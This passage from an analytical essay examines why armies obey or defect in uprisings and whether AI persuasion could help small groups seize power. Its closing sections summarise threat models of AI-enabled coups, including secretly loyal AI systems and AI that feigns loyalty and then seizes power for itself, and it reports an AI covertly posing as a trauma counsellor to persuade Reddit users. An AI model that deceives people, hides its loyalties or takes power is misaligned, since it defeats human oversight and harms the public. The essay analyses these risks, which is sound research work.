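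In her account, rulers and officers were improvising too. Ben Ali continued a private visit to the Emirates when the protests began, and the government's response only really started after he returned on 27 December 2010. Mubarak's circle believed its own slogan that Egypt was not Tunisia. Officers were often unsure what their colleagues would do, how strong the regime was or whether its foreign allies would help.

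Morocco is her most useful comparison because its army never had to choose. Protests took place in more than 50 locations on 20 February 2011, but the king quickly offered reforms and the authorities used force selectively. Ten people died in eight months. Nobody asked the army to carry out a massacre, so its loyalty is little evidence of what it would have done if the king had handled the protests as Ben Ali did.

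A structuralist can reply that a theory formed after one uprising can still predict the next. Bellin had classified the Arab armies years before 2011. Bennani-Chraïbi also accepts that the form of the state and a country's social divisions affect which coalitions form, and that regimes draw on past experience when responding to a crisis. She denies only that these conditions automatically determine loyalty or defection.

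Hindsight can also distort accounts of contingency. Once a ruler has fallen, his delay looks like a blunder, and we may treat one meeting as the turning point because we know what followed. In 2017, Bennani-Chraïbi credited the Syrian regime with "foresight" for learning from its neighbours, while noting that it had survived "at least a few years". Seven years later it collapsed. A historian writing now could describe the same decisions of 2011 as the beginning of Assad's downfall, since they started a war that exhausted his army. To judge how much foresight those decisions showed, we would need to know what Assad's advisers expected at the time.

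## What surveys and experiments with soldiers and officials show

Asking soldiers what they expect while a crisis is still going on avoids hindsight. During the mass protests in Algeria in 2019 and 2020, the political scientist Sharan Grewal surveyed 2,235 people who said they were serving or had served in the armed forces (*Military Repression and Restraint in Algeria*, 2023). He also tested whether a few sentences about the protests changed what they expected the army to do.

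### Algeria in 1988 and 2019

The army has dominated Algerian politics since the country won independence from France. When an economic crisis led to riots in 1988, the army crushed them and killed hundreds of people. President Chadli Bendjedid then allowed fairly free elections, but in 1992 the army cancelled them because an Islamist party was about to win. The civil war that followed killed more than 200,000 people.

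On 22 February 2019 Algerians began marching every week against a fifth term for President Abdelaziz Bouteflika, whom a stroke had left almost fully paralysed. On 26 March the army's chief of staff, Ahmed Gaid Salah, called for Bouteflika's removal on medical grounds. On 2 April he demanded Bouteflika's immediate removal, and Bouteflika resigned two hours later. The protests continued for almost another year, increasingly against the generals, but soldiers never fired on the protesters, only one of whom died.

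The generals had power and money to protect in both years, so a simple structural explanation would have predicted repression both times. Grewal argues that some kinds of coup-proofing leave armies more choice than others. Like earlier structuralists, he expects stacked armies to shoot and armies that resent a favoured rival force to defect. But some rulers buy the army's loyalty with a share of wealth and political influence, which Grewal calls power-sharing. The generals then have reason to defend the regime but can't be sure their subordinates will, as in Mubarak's Egypt. In these armies, he argues, the protesters' tactics, the attitude of the country's arms supplier and memories of earlier uprisings can decide whether the army represses or defects.

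A structuralist could reply that the generals gave up very little in 2019. Gaid Salah had been loyal to Bouteflika for years, but Grewal (2019) points out in *Why Algeria's army abandoned Bouteflika* that the president could barely move and that the ruling elites had put him forward again only because they couldn't agree on a successor. Gaid Salah could hope to save himself and the army by abandoning Bouteflika. The regime then held a presidential election and adopted a new constitution without the protest movement. This could explain why the army dropped Bouteflika, but not why it was so patient with crowds who later demanded that the generals go too.

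### Finding soldiers on Facebook

Interviewing soldiers in person was too dangerous. The local partner of the Arab Barometer, a regional polling project, had spent more than a year under house arrest for running a survey before the protests. So Grewal bought Facebook advertisements inviting Algerians to take an academic survey about politics. One went to all 19 million Algerian users, and another to the 1.8 million Facebook had classified as interested in the military. In all, 18,744 people completed the survey, and 3,993 said they had military experience.

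Grewal tried to check whether respondents who claimed military service were telling the truth. He asked some respondents whether a sergeant or a corporal has the higher rank, and 72% of the self-described military personnel answered correctly, compared with 37% of the civilians. He then removed people who got this wrong and people who gave inconsistent answers, such as conscripts who said they were officers. He also removed anyone who claimed to be a general and 716 people who gave no rank.

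The remaining sample had 680 soldiers, 1,073 non-commissioned officers, 412 junior officers and 70 senior officers. About a third were still serving. The army made up about 65% of the sample, matching its share of the real armed forces, but there are no public figures to check the ranks against. The question about sergeants is also a weak test, since more than a third of civilians could pass it. Grewal, Kilavuz and Kubinec (2019) counted 90 senior officers in *Algeria's Uprising*, a report on the survey's first three months. The later checks must have removed at least 20 of them, which suggests that results for the senior ranks need particular care.

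### Differences by rank

In the first three months of the protests, soldiers and junior officers largely agreed with the protesters. About 80% of them wanted a complete change of the political system, compared with 58% of senior officers. But even among senior officers, who had the most to protect, 83% supported Bouteflika's resignation.

Between 45% and 50% of military respondents wanted the army to referee politics, and junior and senior officers differed less on this question. A captain who wouldn't shoot protesters to save Bouteflika might therefore still resist a civilian government that tried to control the army.

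Grewal's main question was whether the military would agree or refuse if ordered to repress the protesters. He asked about "the military" because respondents might not admit what they would do themselves, and because a soldier's decision depends partly on what he expects others to do. Of those surveyed, 73.5% thought the military would refuse and 10.5% thought it would agree. These answers measure expectations of the military and do not show what any respondent would have done.

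People who thought the protests were completely nonviolent were about 10 percentage points more likely to expect restraint, and among senior officers the difference was about 35 points. But about 85% of the whole sample saw the protests that way. If the share was similar among senior officers, the 35-point difference comes from comparing about 60 officers with about ten. The causation could also run the other way, because an officer who doesn't want to shoot has a reason to describe the crowd as peaceful.

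Memories of the 1990s also seem to have mattered. Respondents who opposed the 1992 coup were about 4 points more likely to expect restraint if they were old enough to remember the civil war, but there was almost no difference among younger respondents. Grewal interprets this as the army learning from a mistake. However, *Supplementary Materials for Military Repression and Restraint in Algeria* (Grewal 2023) shows that senior officers supported the 1992 coup more than any other rank. If the army did learn a lesson, it was probably weakest among these officers, who would give the orders.

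### Reminding soldiers of what they already knew

During the first four and a half months, Grewal also ran an experiment with 1,659 of the respondents, whom he randomly divided into five groups. Four of the groups each read a short factual statement before answering the question about repression, and the fifth read nothing. The table shows how each statement changed the share who expected restraint.

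| Statement | Respondents | Change in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protesters chant that the army and the people are brothers | Conscripts | +9.3 | 5.3 |
| | Everyone else | −7.5 | 4.0 |
| The opposition wants democratic control of the armed forces | Soldiers | +0.8 | 5.4 |
| | All higher ranks | −10.9 | 4.0 |
| Russia, the main arms supplier, supports the regime | Everyone | −6.6 | 3.7 |
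| The United Nations supports the protests | Everyone | −1.8 | 3.5 |

Only the statement about democratic control had an effect clearly distinguishable from chance by the usual standard, which requires an estimate to be about twice its standard error. The statement reminded people that their institution might lose power, and those above the lowest rank became more likely to expect repression. A structuralist would predict this, and it resembles what happened in Togo, where officers learned from the opposition's resolutions what they stood to lose. But the officers' privileges were the same whichever statement they read, so their expectations also depended on whether they were thinking about the threat. Only 20% of those who read about the opposition's demand had heard of it before.

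Grewal attributes this effect to officers, who gain from power-sharing, but he compared soldiers with everyone above them. In the full sample, more than two thirds of the people in those higher ranks were non-commissioned officers such as sergeants, so the result is weaker evidence about elites than it first appears.

The chant about brotherhood seems to have made conscripts more likely to expect restraint and volunteers less likely. Neither change is clear on its own, but the difference between the two groups is. Grewal suggests that the chant reminded conscripts of what they had in common with the crowd, and volunteers of how they differed from it. This fits the evidence from Tahrir Square that fraternisation swayed some soldiers much more than others. The chant also worked less well on people who were still serving, the only ones who could have been ordered to shoot, than on those who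 had left.

These effects may also be short-lived, since Grewal notes that the influence of such brief statements usually disappears within days or even hours. That might be long enough in a coup, but it would be little help to a protest movement that has to restrain an army for a year.

### Where Tunisian officers came from

Grewal also surveyed 72 retired senior officers in Tunisia, who had held the kind of post a ruler depends on, and asked how they would respond to an order to fire on protesters. According to his summary for Good Authority, officers from the country's neglected interior, where many protests begin, were almost twice as likely to side with the protesters as officers from the coast. Officers dissatisfied with the military's political influence were also significantly more supportive of defection.

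Both findings favour a structural explanation, since an officer's birthplace and his complaints about policy predate any crisis. But the effect of birthplace depends on who is protesting. If a protest began in a wealthy coastal suburb, the same officers from the interior might feel much less sympathy for it.

The officers were also answering from retirement, years after a revolution that made refusing to shoot look honourable. Grewal offers a real case consistent with their answers. In May 2017 President Beji Caid Essebsi publicly asked the army to defend an oil site at Tataouine, in the interior, and ten days later soldiers let protesters break in and shut down the pump. We don't know what orders those soldiers had, and letting a crowd close a pump is far less risky for an officer than abandoning a president.

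### Radio messages to the Lord's Resistance Army

Neither survey can show whether a message changes what armed people do when their lives are at stake. The best evidence on this comes from the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), a rebel group that Joseph Kony formed in northern Uganda in 1988. It abducted many of its fighters as children and often forced them to kill relatives. Leaving was extremely dangerous because fighters could be killed for any sign of disloyalty.

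Radio stations broadcast messages urging these fighters to come home. Parents promised to forgive their children, former fighters described their new lives, and presenters explained the government's amnesty and where to surrender safely. Armand, Atwell and Gomes (2020) measured the effect of these broadcasts across four countries between 2008 and 2015 in *The Reach of Radio*.

Comparing places with and without messages could be misleading, because the stations might have chosen to broadcast where the conflict was already changing. Armand and colleagues therefore relied on hills, which block FM signals more or less at random. They divided the region into squares about 14 kilometres wide, calculated how much messaging reached each one, and compared each square with itself as stations opened and expanded.

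*Rebel radio* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, reports that the broadcasts accounted for 297 of the 2,073 departures from the LRA in these years, or about one in seven, and prevented roughly 1,151 deaths. In an earlier version from 2018, Armand and colleagues attributed 520 departures to the broadcasts, so the exact number is quite uncertain. In a survey of former fighters in northern Congo, 95.5% had heard the messages or heard other members discussing them, and 67% said the messages had influenced their decision to leave. The survey could not include fighters who heard the same messages and stayed.

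This is strong evidence that words can lead people to take a potentially fatal risk. But many of the fighters had never chosen to join, and probably wanted to leave long before they heard a broadcast. The broadcasts gave them practical information, such as whether the army would shoot them when they surrendered. Armand and colleagues can't separate the effect of new information like this from the effect of the emotional appeals.

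Material conditions also affected how well the messages worked. Their effect was larger when the price of cotton rose and smaller when the price of groundnut oil rose. Armand and colleagues couldn't establish exactly why, but small farmers grow cotton, so a higher price may have made civilian life more attractive and the messages more persuasive.

### Lobbyists and state legislators

In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) tested whether lobbyists can persuade legislators, using four experiments in two American state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. In each, a lobbyist gave randomly chosen members information about pending legislation. In the first, in a southern state, an advocate for veterans briefed legislators in their offices, and the researchers counted how many cosponsored the bills. In the other three, in a northern state, college lobbyists sent legislators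 written material and asked them to tweet their support.

| Experiment | Public support without the information | Public support with the information |
|---|---|---|
| Southern state, 2016 | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| Northern state, 2016 | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Northern state, 2017 | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Northern state, 2018 | 0% | 0% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The experiments can't rule out small effects, since the result for the southern state is compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 3. But they are evidence against the idea that a well-informed message from an interested party will usually persuade a politician to act, even when the action has almost no downside.

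In the southern state, a member of the legislature's own nonpartisan staff gave the same information to other legislators, and 26.7% supported the bills. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust staff more than lobbyists. This is plausible, but the staffer happened to brief more legislators on two bills that were already popular. Adjusting for this gives an estimated effect of 4 points with a standard error of 3.1, which is too uncertain to show that the staffer changed anyone's mind. An earlier experiment, in which the same staffer raised cosponsorship by about 5 points, provides better support.

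The setting may matter as well. Camp and colleagues cite another experiment in which lobbyists influenced a legislator's position when they made their case to one of the legislator's staff over dinner, but not when they made the same case in the capitol building.

### Mayors who learned about a cheap policy

Brazilian mayors have considerable power over what their towns do, so persuading one can change policy directly. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran an experiment with 1,818 mayors at a convention in Brasília. They invited about half to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, and 37.9% of those invited attended.

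Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether the town was sending such letters. About 32% of towns in the comparison group were sending them. Attending the session raised the chance that a town did so by 10 percentage points. Since most of the invited mayors didn't attend, the invitation itself would have raised it by only about 4 points, or roughly 33 towns out of 881.

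A single short session produced a lasting change in what officials did. But the letters were cheap and easy to send, they brought in money, nobody was trying to talk the mayors out of them, and a trusted association of municipalities had organised the session. The experiment shows that useful information can persuade people who have no strong reason to resist it, which is much easier than persuading someone to act against his interests.

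In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, to predict how much an early childhood programme would improve test scores, then showed them the result of a real study. On average, officials moved their estimates a little over a third of the way towards the study's result. About a quarter did not change their estimates, and 15% moved them in the wrong direction, although rounding may explain some of this because officials could answer only in fairly large steps.

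So even on a low-stakes subject, the same evidence affected different officials very differently. Averages like these are of limited use to someone who needs to change a particular minister's mind.

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) worked with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank to show results from academic studies to policymakers, other development staff and researchers. Participants changed their beliefs more when the results were better than they had expected than when they were worse, and paid little attention to how precise the results were. Before seeing the results, policymakers were more optimistic and more certain about the programmes than researchers were, though they reported knowing less about them.

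If officers react to news about a coup in the same way, it might be easier for a plotter to convince his allies that they are winning than for their opponents to warn them. But the evidence for this bias is mixed. Hjort and colleagues looked for it among Brazilian officials and did not find it, though the officials gave too little weight to a study's size. Participants in both studies risked nothing by changing their minds. A colonel who trusts an exaggerated report about troop movements may be killed as a result, which should make him more careful, but he may also have only minutes to check it.

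### From these people to a general in a coup

No experiment has randomly assigned messages to generals during a coup, so each of these studies resembles that situation only in part. Grewal surveyed members of the Algerian army during a real crisis, but they were anonymous, none was a general, and they risked nothing by answering. The legislators and mayors held real power, but the decisions studied did not put them at risk of prison. The rebels risked their lives, but most of them did not command anyone.

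The rebels also had an easier decision because a fighter who reached a UN base was safe whether or not anyone followed him. The amnesty did not depend on the LRA's defeat. A general's safety, however, depends on what the other generals do, so a message may have to change his expectations of them as well as his view of the ruler.

Small average effects could still matter. Suppose every general thinks the ruler has a 60% chance of falling, and a message raises that estimate to 70%. Only generals whose defection thresholds lie between those two numbers would change their decisions. Among a dozen generals that might be one person or nobody, but as in the earlier example of ten officers, one defection can sometimes lead the rest to defect. The persuader would have to know who was close to changing sides, or else reach everyone.

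Time is another difference. The LRA's fighters could hear the same appeal for months or years, and the mayors had more than a year to act on what they had learned, but some coups are over within a day. A persuader then has less time to repeat his appeal, but the general also has less time to check what he hears or ask for advice.

The messages that seem to have worked often came from credible sources, such as a parent, a former fighter or an association the mayors already trusted. The researchers mostly did not vary the source, so they can't show that this was why the messages worked. But it fits the Tunisian case, in which Samir Tarhouni's lie about his orders worked on officers who knew him. Generals know that a plotter, like the lobbyists, has an interest in what he is saying.

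A plotter who needs a general only to stay in his barracks asks less of him than the radio stations asked of the LRA's fighters. Like the stations, he can promise immunity. But nobody can yet have seen him keep that promise, whereas more than 27,000 former combatants had gone home under the Ugandan amnesty, and some of them described it on the radio.

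## What AI persuasion experiments show, and whether the results apply to elites

Those studies tested persuasion by parents, lobbyists and researchers, not by AI. A chatbot can argue with thousands of people at once and answer each objection within a second. If it also argues better than people do, an AI may be more likely to persuade a minister than the lobbyists' failure with state legislators suggests.

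*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference between AI and human persuaders, though results varied widely between studies. Newer models have done better. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report four preregistered experiments in which AI systems and skilled humans tried to persuade 6,923 people in 18,978 text conversations.

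### AI against debaters and canvassers

Three of the experiments measured attitudes. Members of an online survey panel rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. They were randomly assigned an AI or a human persuader and weren't told which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. A persuader's effect is how much more its partners agreed with the proposal afterwards than the control group did, adjusting for initial views.

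| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top laypeople from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The 4.1-point gap is between these coached debaters and the AI in the same experiment. The same comparison before coaching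 gave a gap of 6.0 points.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' speed and message length. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. With these limits, it also made only about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and across all the groups the number of claims closely correlated with the size of the persuasive effect. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

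This suggests that the AI won more by volume than by eloquence or insight into people. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the humans, who, unlike a real campaign, could not paste in prepared text. But the source of the advantage matters for elites, because a general who reads two short messages between meetings gets something closer to the slowed-down AI.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

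These effects mostly faded. In September 2026 the researchers asked participants about the same policies again, typically ten months after the conversation, and 2,782 answered. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the original one. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study that Hackenburg also led, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. Fading would matter to a plotter who spent the previous year trying to win over a general and then lost contact, but hardly to one who needs the general's help on the night they talk.

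### When people can ignore the chatbot

Researchers paid these participants to complete a conversation, but a general could end one at any time. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion under conditions closer to ordinary use. Of 3,160 participants, some spent eight weeks with a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The hidden persuasion moved answers to a yes-or-no question by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved them by about 21.

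Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, since a chatbot can't make people listen to an argument. This seems right about the public but applies less clearly to elites. A plotter needs the attention of perhaps a dozen people and may have the standing to demand it.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the results of these studies have not carried over to the real world, even though any campaign or intelligence agency could use the same models. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also gives more weight to AI's limited visible impact than to the experiments, and places AI's overall persuasive ability between the median person's and the median professional's.

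Experiments can also understate what AI can do, because researchers usually have to follow ethical rules that wouldn't constrain a plotter. Linch describes a covert study in which researchers let an AI post on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Its accounts, one of which posed as a trauma counsellor, did better than about 98% of users. When OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that the same model wrote openly, it scored around the 78th percentile. Lying may not explain the whole difference, because the two studies measured persuasion differently.

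None of these experiments tested persuasion on officers, ministers or legislators. Whether the results apply to them depends on how their situation differs from that of someone answering a survey at home.

### Higher stakes

A general who may be shot for changing sides is plausibly harder to persuade than a panel member who loses nothing by changing his mind about a policy. There is little evidence for this, though, because no experiment has involved stakes close to the general's.

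The experiments show that effects on attitudes are a poor guide to effects on actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. But the conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most action. Presenting many facts, the method that beat the debaters, might therefore be the wrong way to persuade a colonel to move his troops.

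Where more money is involved, the results are mixed. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), Maier, Wong and colleagues asked participants how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. Participants advised by an AI rated the advice as much more convincing than those advised by a human did. But they gave the charity £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and chance could explain the differences. This is weak evidence that larger stakes make people harder to persuade, because the researchers had not told the AI to persuade anyone, and it mostly went along with what people already wanted. When the researchers asked the model for its own choice, it gave away the whole £97 every time, but the amounts it suggested to participants averaged about £37.

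*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) instructed models to manipulate people and measured the effect on decisions involving real money. The effect was clear in finance but not in health or public policy, even though similar sums were at stake, so success in one subject does not guarantee success in another.

People can be persuaded even when the stakes are high. Radio messages helped bring fighters out of the Lord's Resistance Army, although leaving put their lives at risk. I think high stakes probably reduce the average effect of persuasion, because people take more care when a mistake could ruin them. But a frightened officer with an hour to decide may be unusually eager for advice.

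### Private information

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. That lead could have narrowed because the humans did better with informed people, so it doesn't show whether AI moved those people less. We therefore can't infer from it that AI would persuade a general less, though he knows far more about his army than any panel member knows about housing or taxes. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found no sign that following a wider range of news, or being more familiar with AI, changed how far a model moved people.

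A model can draw on a huge public record about a tax proposal, but it may have no information about the mood in a particular barracks, which a general is likely to know well. If AI persuades mainly by producing more relevant facts than a human can, it should lose much of its advantage when those facts are secret and its target knows them better. This is only a plausible inference, and it would fail if the plotter gave the model intelligence reports.

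Secrecy can also help a persuader. A panel member who doubts a claim about tax revenue can look it up, but an officer who reads that the garrison commander in another city has changed sides may have no way to check in time. He is probably easier to mislead about other units than about his own.

### Suspicion of the source

The evidence from AI persuasion experiments is much better, and most of it points to a smaller effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Their views shifted by 12.6 points when they saw no label and by 13.1 when a prominent label identified the chatbot as AI. When they saw its instructions as well as the label, including the order to hide that it was trying to persuade them, the shift fell to 6.3 points. Learning what the chatbot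 was trying to do reduced its effect, while the label told people little because nearly everyone had already recognised it as an AI.

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) obtained a similar result with a much vaguer warning. They told people that chatbots can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warnings reduced the change in people's views by about 48%. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), the strongest message about political bias reduced persuasion by 28%.

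Generals and ministers have little need for such a warning, because they spend their careers among people who want something from them. We might therefore expect AI to have at most half its usual effect on them.

But in *Just the Facts* (2026), telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect on their belief in conspiracy theories. Orchinik and Rand suggest that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs than for political attitudes. Someone who knows that an advocate is biased can discount his opinion of a policy but may still accept his evidence. Similarly, a suspicious general might ignore a chatbot's praise of the plotters but still believe a convincing photograph of tanks outside the ministry.

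A plotter can also hide the source of a message. In these experiments, people were warned about a chatbot they knew they were talking to. Such warnings would be less useful to a general who thinks he is exchanging messages with an old classmate.

### Advisers and rivals who answer back

Most participants in these experiments heard only one side. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, compared hearing one side with hearing a debate. They asked 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. In some sessions a single AI argued for an answer that was right half the time, and in others two copies of the same model argued against each other.

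When a lone AI argued against an answer that a participant had got right, the participant abandoned that answer in about half of the 140 sessions. When a second AI argued the other side, participants with mainstream views changed their answer in 24% of debates, compared with 38% of sessions with one AI. The difference was smaller among the sceptics and could be due to chance. Overall, participants were right 70% of the time after a debate and 60% after hearing one AI.

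Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) that AI could raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it. They also found that a later correction reversed the increase.

Elites are much more likely than panel members to hear someone rebut the AI's claims. A minister has a private office, a general has a staff and an intelligence branch, and the ruler's supporters will be calling both. The evidence therefore suggests that one-sided experiments overstate the effect on a well-advised person, especially if the AI's claims are false. If the claims are true, as when the ruler really is losing, rebuttals might weaken them less.

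This protection depends on the answer arriving before the decision. Rahman and colleagues' debates gave each side three turns, but plotters often cut telephone lines and arrest the people who would reply. An adviser may also be the easiest person to deceive because he handles more messages than his general does, and the general trusts what he passes on.

### Commitment to colleagues

None of these experiments varied how committed participants were to one another. Panel members answer alone and owe nothing to the other participants, whereas an officer who defects may be abandoning people he has served with for twenty years, or ordering his soldiers to fight them.

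The closest evidence concerns party loyalty. AEI, an American think tank, describes an experiment in which a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The researchers ran similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, where the shifts averaged about ten points, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The American voters may have moved less because they were more attached to their candidate, or because they had been hearing about Trump for a decade and there was less to tell them. A voter can desert their party in a survey without any other member finding out.

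Loyalty to colleagues may make officers harder for a stranger to persuade but easier for a colleague, as happened with General Xu and with the commanders who joined Samir Tarhouni. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that all their persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, and that AI may not keep its advantage when competing with someone the listener already knows. A plotter could get round this by having the AI write messages for a trusted friend to send, but nobody has tested how much the AI would add to what the friend could write himself.

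### Public accountability

Ministers and legislators have to publicly defend what they do, while survey answers are anonymous. A private change of mind may therefore not affect how they act. Costello and colleagues found some evidence of this when they asked participants to write mock social media posts. Participants wrote much more accurate posts after talking to an AI that argued against a conspiracy theory. An AI that promoted the theory raised their belief in it but had little effect on their posts. People seem to have been reluctant to repeat in public a claim they had only recently accepted, perhaps because they doubted they could defend it.

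If legislators are similar, a misleading AI will affect their votes less than their private opinions. But the posts were imaginary, and the petition experiment shows that AI can also move people to act outside a survey. The effect of accountability also depends on whom someone expects to answer to. At Vichy, publicity gave members who feared Pétain's supporters a reason to vote yes. An AI might help such a member most by giving him a respectable explanation for a vote he already wanted to cast. The attitude experiments would not detect this, because his opinion would not have changed.

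### Attitude points and the chance that a ruler will fall

Suppose that, despite all these differences, an AI could move a general as far as it moved the panel members, by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. He would agree more strongly with a statement such as "the president ought to resign." He would not necessarily think the president 13 percentage points more likely to fall, because people can be certain that a ruler deserves to go and equally certain that he will stay.

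A message can lead an officer to defect by lowering his defection threshold or by raising his estimate of the chance that the ruler will fall. A change in attitude mainly affects the threshold. The officer whose gain and loss from defecting are both 8 has a threshold of 0.50. Suppose an AI makes him so ashamed of serving the president that defecting becomes worth 2 units more to him whether or not the president falls. His gain rises to 10, his loss falls to 6 and his threshold drops to 0.375. He now defects if he thinks the president has a 40% chance of falling, but still obeys if he thinks the chance is 20%. Nobody knows how many attitude points would produce those 2 units, and the number might differ from one officer to the next.

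A general's estimate of the president's chances is a forecast, and he will suffer if it is wrong. Experiments on factual beliefs are therefore a better guide to that estimate than experiments on policy attitudes. But the facts in those experiments were already settled, whereas whether the president falls depends partly on what the other generals do.

For this reason, many successful conversations may produce no defections. If an AI privately convinced each of twelve generals that the president should go, and none knew about the others, each might still expect to be alone in defecting. However, a false report that seven of them had already defected could raise every general's estimate of how many others would defect, without changing anyone's opinion of the president. The generals could check the report by calling one another, which participants in these experiments had no reason to do.

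## What each explanation implies for AI-enabled seizures of power

A small group that wanted to seize power with the help of AI persuasion would need more than a persuasive model. For the AI's arguments to make the difference, five things would have to be true:

1. The group still needs the cooperation of people who could refuse.
2. Conditions before the attempt have not fixed what those people will do.
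3. Their choices depend on beliefs that someone else's messages can change.
4. AI changes those beliefs more than rival persuaders do.
5. Once everyone has used the tools available to them, the overall effect favours the group over its opponents.

If the strongest structural explanation is right, the second premise is false. Under the weaker ones, it is true of at least a few people. Someone who believes in contingent choice will accept the second premise but may still deny the third, since persuasion can't always change a contingent choice. If the first premise is false, the argument about persuasion fails only because the group has nobody left to persuade.

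### Replacing people instead of persuading them

Human Rights Watch (2012) warned that autonomous weapons could give a dictator an army that would never refuse an order. It listed leaders who failed to seize or keep power because troops would not fire on their people, including the Soviet coup plotters of 1991 and Hosni Mubarak. The list also includes Ben Ali, whose army seems to have stayed loyal until he left Tunisia, but the general point doesn't depend on his case.

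*AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three dangers from AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. A leader might openly make the AI systems in an army or government obey him alone. Someone, most likely the head of an AI company, might build systems that appear to serve the state but are secretly loyal to him. Or a few people might keep the most capable AI to themselves.

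The group would not have to automate a whole army to seize power. Forethought points out that 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and ten carried out Ghana's 1981 coup. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that controlling 10% of a country's military AI might be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

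Persuasion has a fairly small place in the report, mainly in the discussion of conventional coups and of elected leaders who gradually remove the checks on their power. In these cases, AI might help a president win elections and form alliances, or help plotters convince officers that a coup has already succeeded. But the report leaves open how large an advantage AI will have in persuasion and strategy, partly because adding workers seems to help less with these tasks than with technological research.

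A rough calculation shows why replacing officials with AI could matter more than persuading them. Suppose a plot needs five officials to go along with it, and each has a 50% chance of doing so, whatever the others do. All five will go along about 3% of the time. If AI persuasion raised each official's chance to 60%, the chance that all five go along would rise to about 8%. But if AI systems loyal to the plotter took over three of the five jobs, only two officials would need to go along, and both would do so 25% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real officials' choices would not be independent, because officials watch one another.

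However, a president who wants the army's robots to obey him personally may need ministers, legislators, procurement officials and judges to allow it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, officials resign in protest when a president gives government jobs to AI systems that put his directives first, but the judiciary lets him continue. Agreeing to such a replacement would resemble the votes of 1933 and 1940, because the people involved would be giving up their power to refuse later. Persuasion might work better on them than on a general during a coup, since the decision would look less dangerous and the president could give respectable reasons, such as keeping up with a foreign army. His opponents would also have months to answer him. So the first premise could be true while elites are deciding whether to automate and false a few years later.

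Building a loyal robot army may also be harder than these scenarios suggest. Militaries usually buy new technology slowly, though Hadshar told the 80,000 Hours podcast that this worries her more than it reassures her. An army used to moving slowly may have little practice at vetting new systems when a war or an arms race suddenly forces it to hurry. Davidson told AXRP that a real military might use hundreds of different AI systems, so a company might find it very hard to keep secret control of them all.

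The AI might also not stay loyal. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that the power of autonomous AI does not come from the state, and that legal officials cannot hold it to account. If so, a ruler could be wrong to expect more obedience from AI than from soldiers. But this would deter only a ruler who realised it. Forethought notes that a coup using AI that merely appeared loyal might succeed at first, until the AI seized power for itself.

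### Whether the remaining people can be moved

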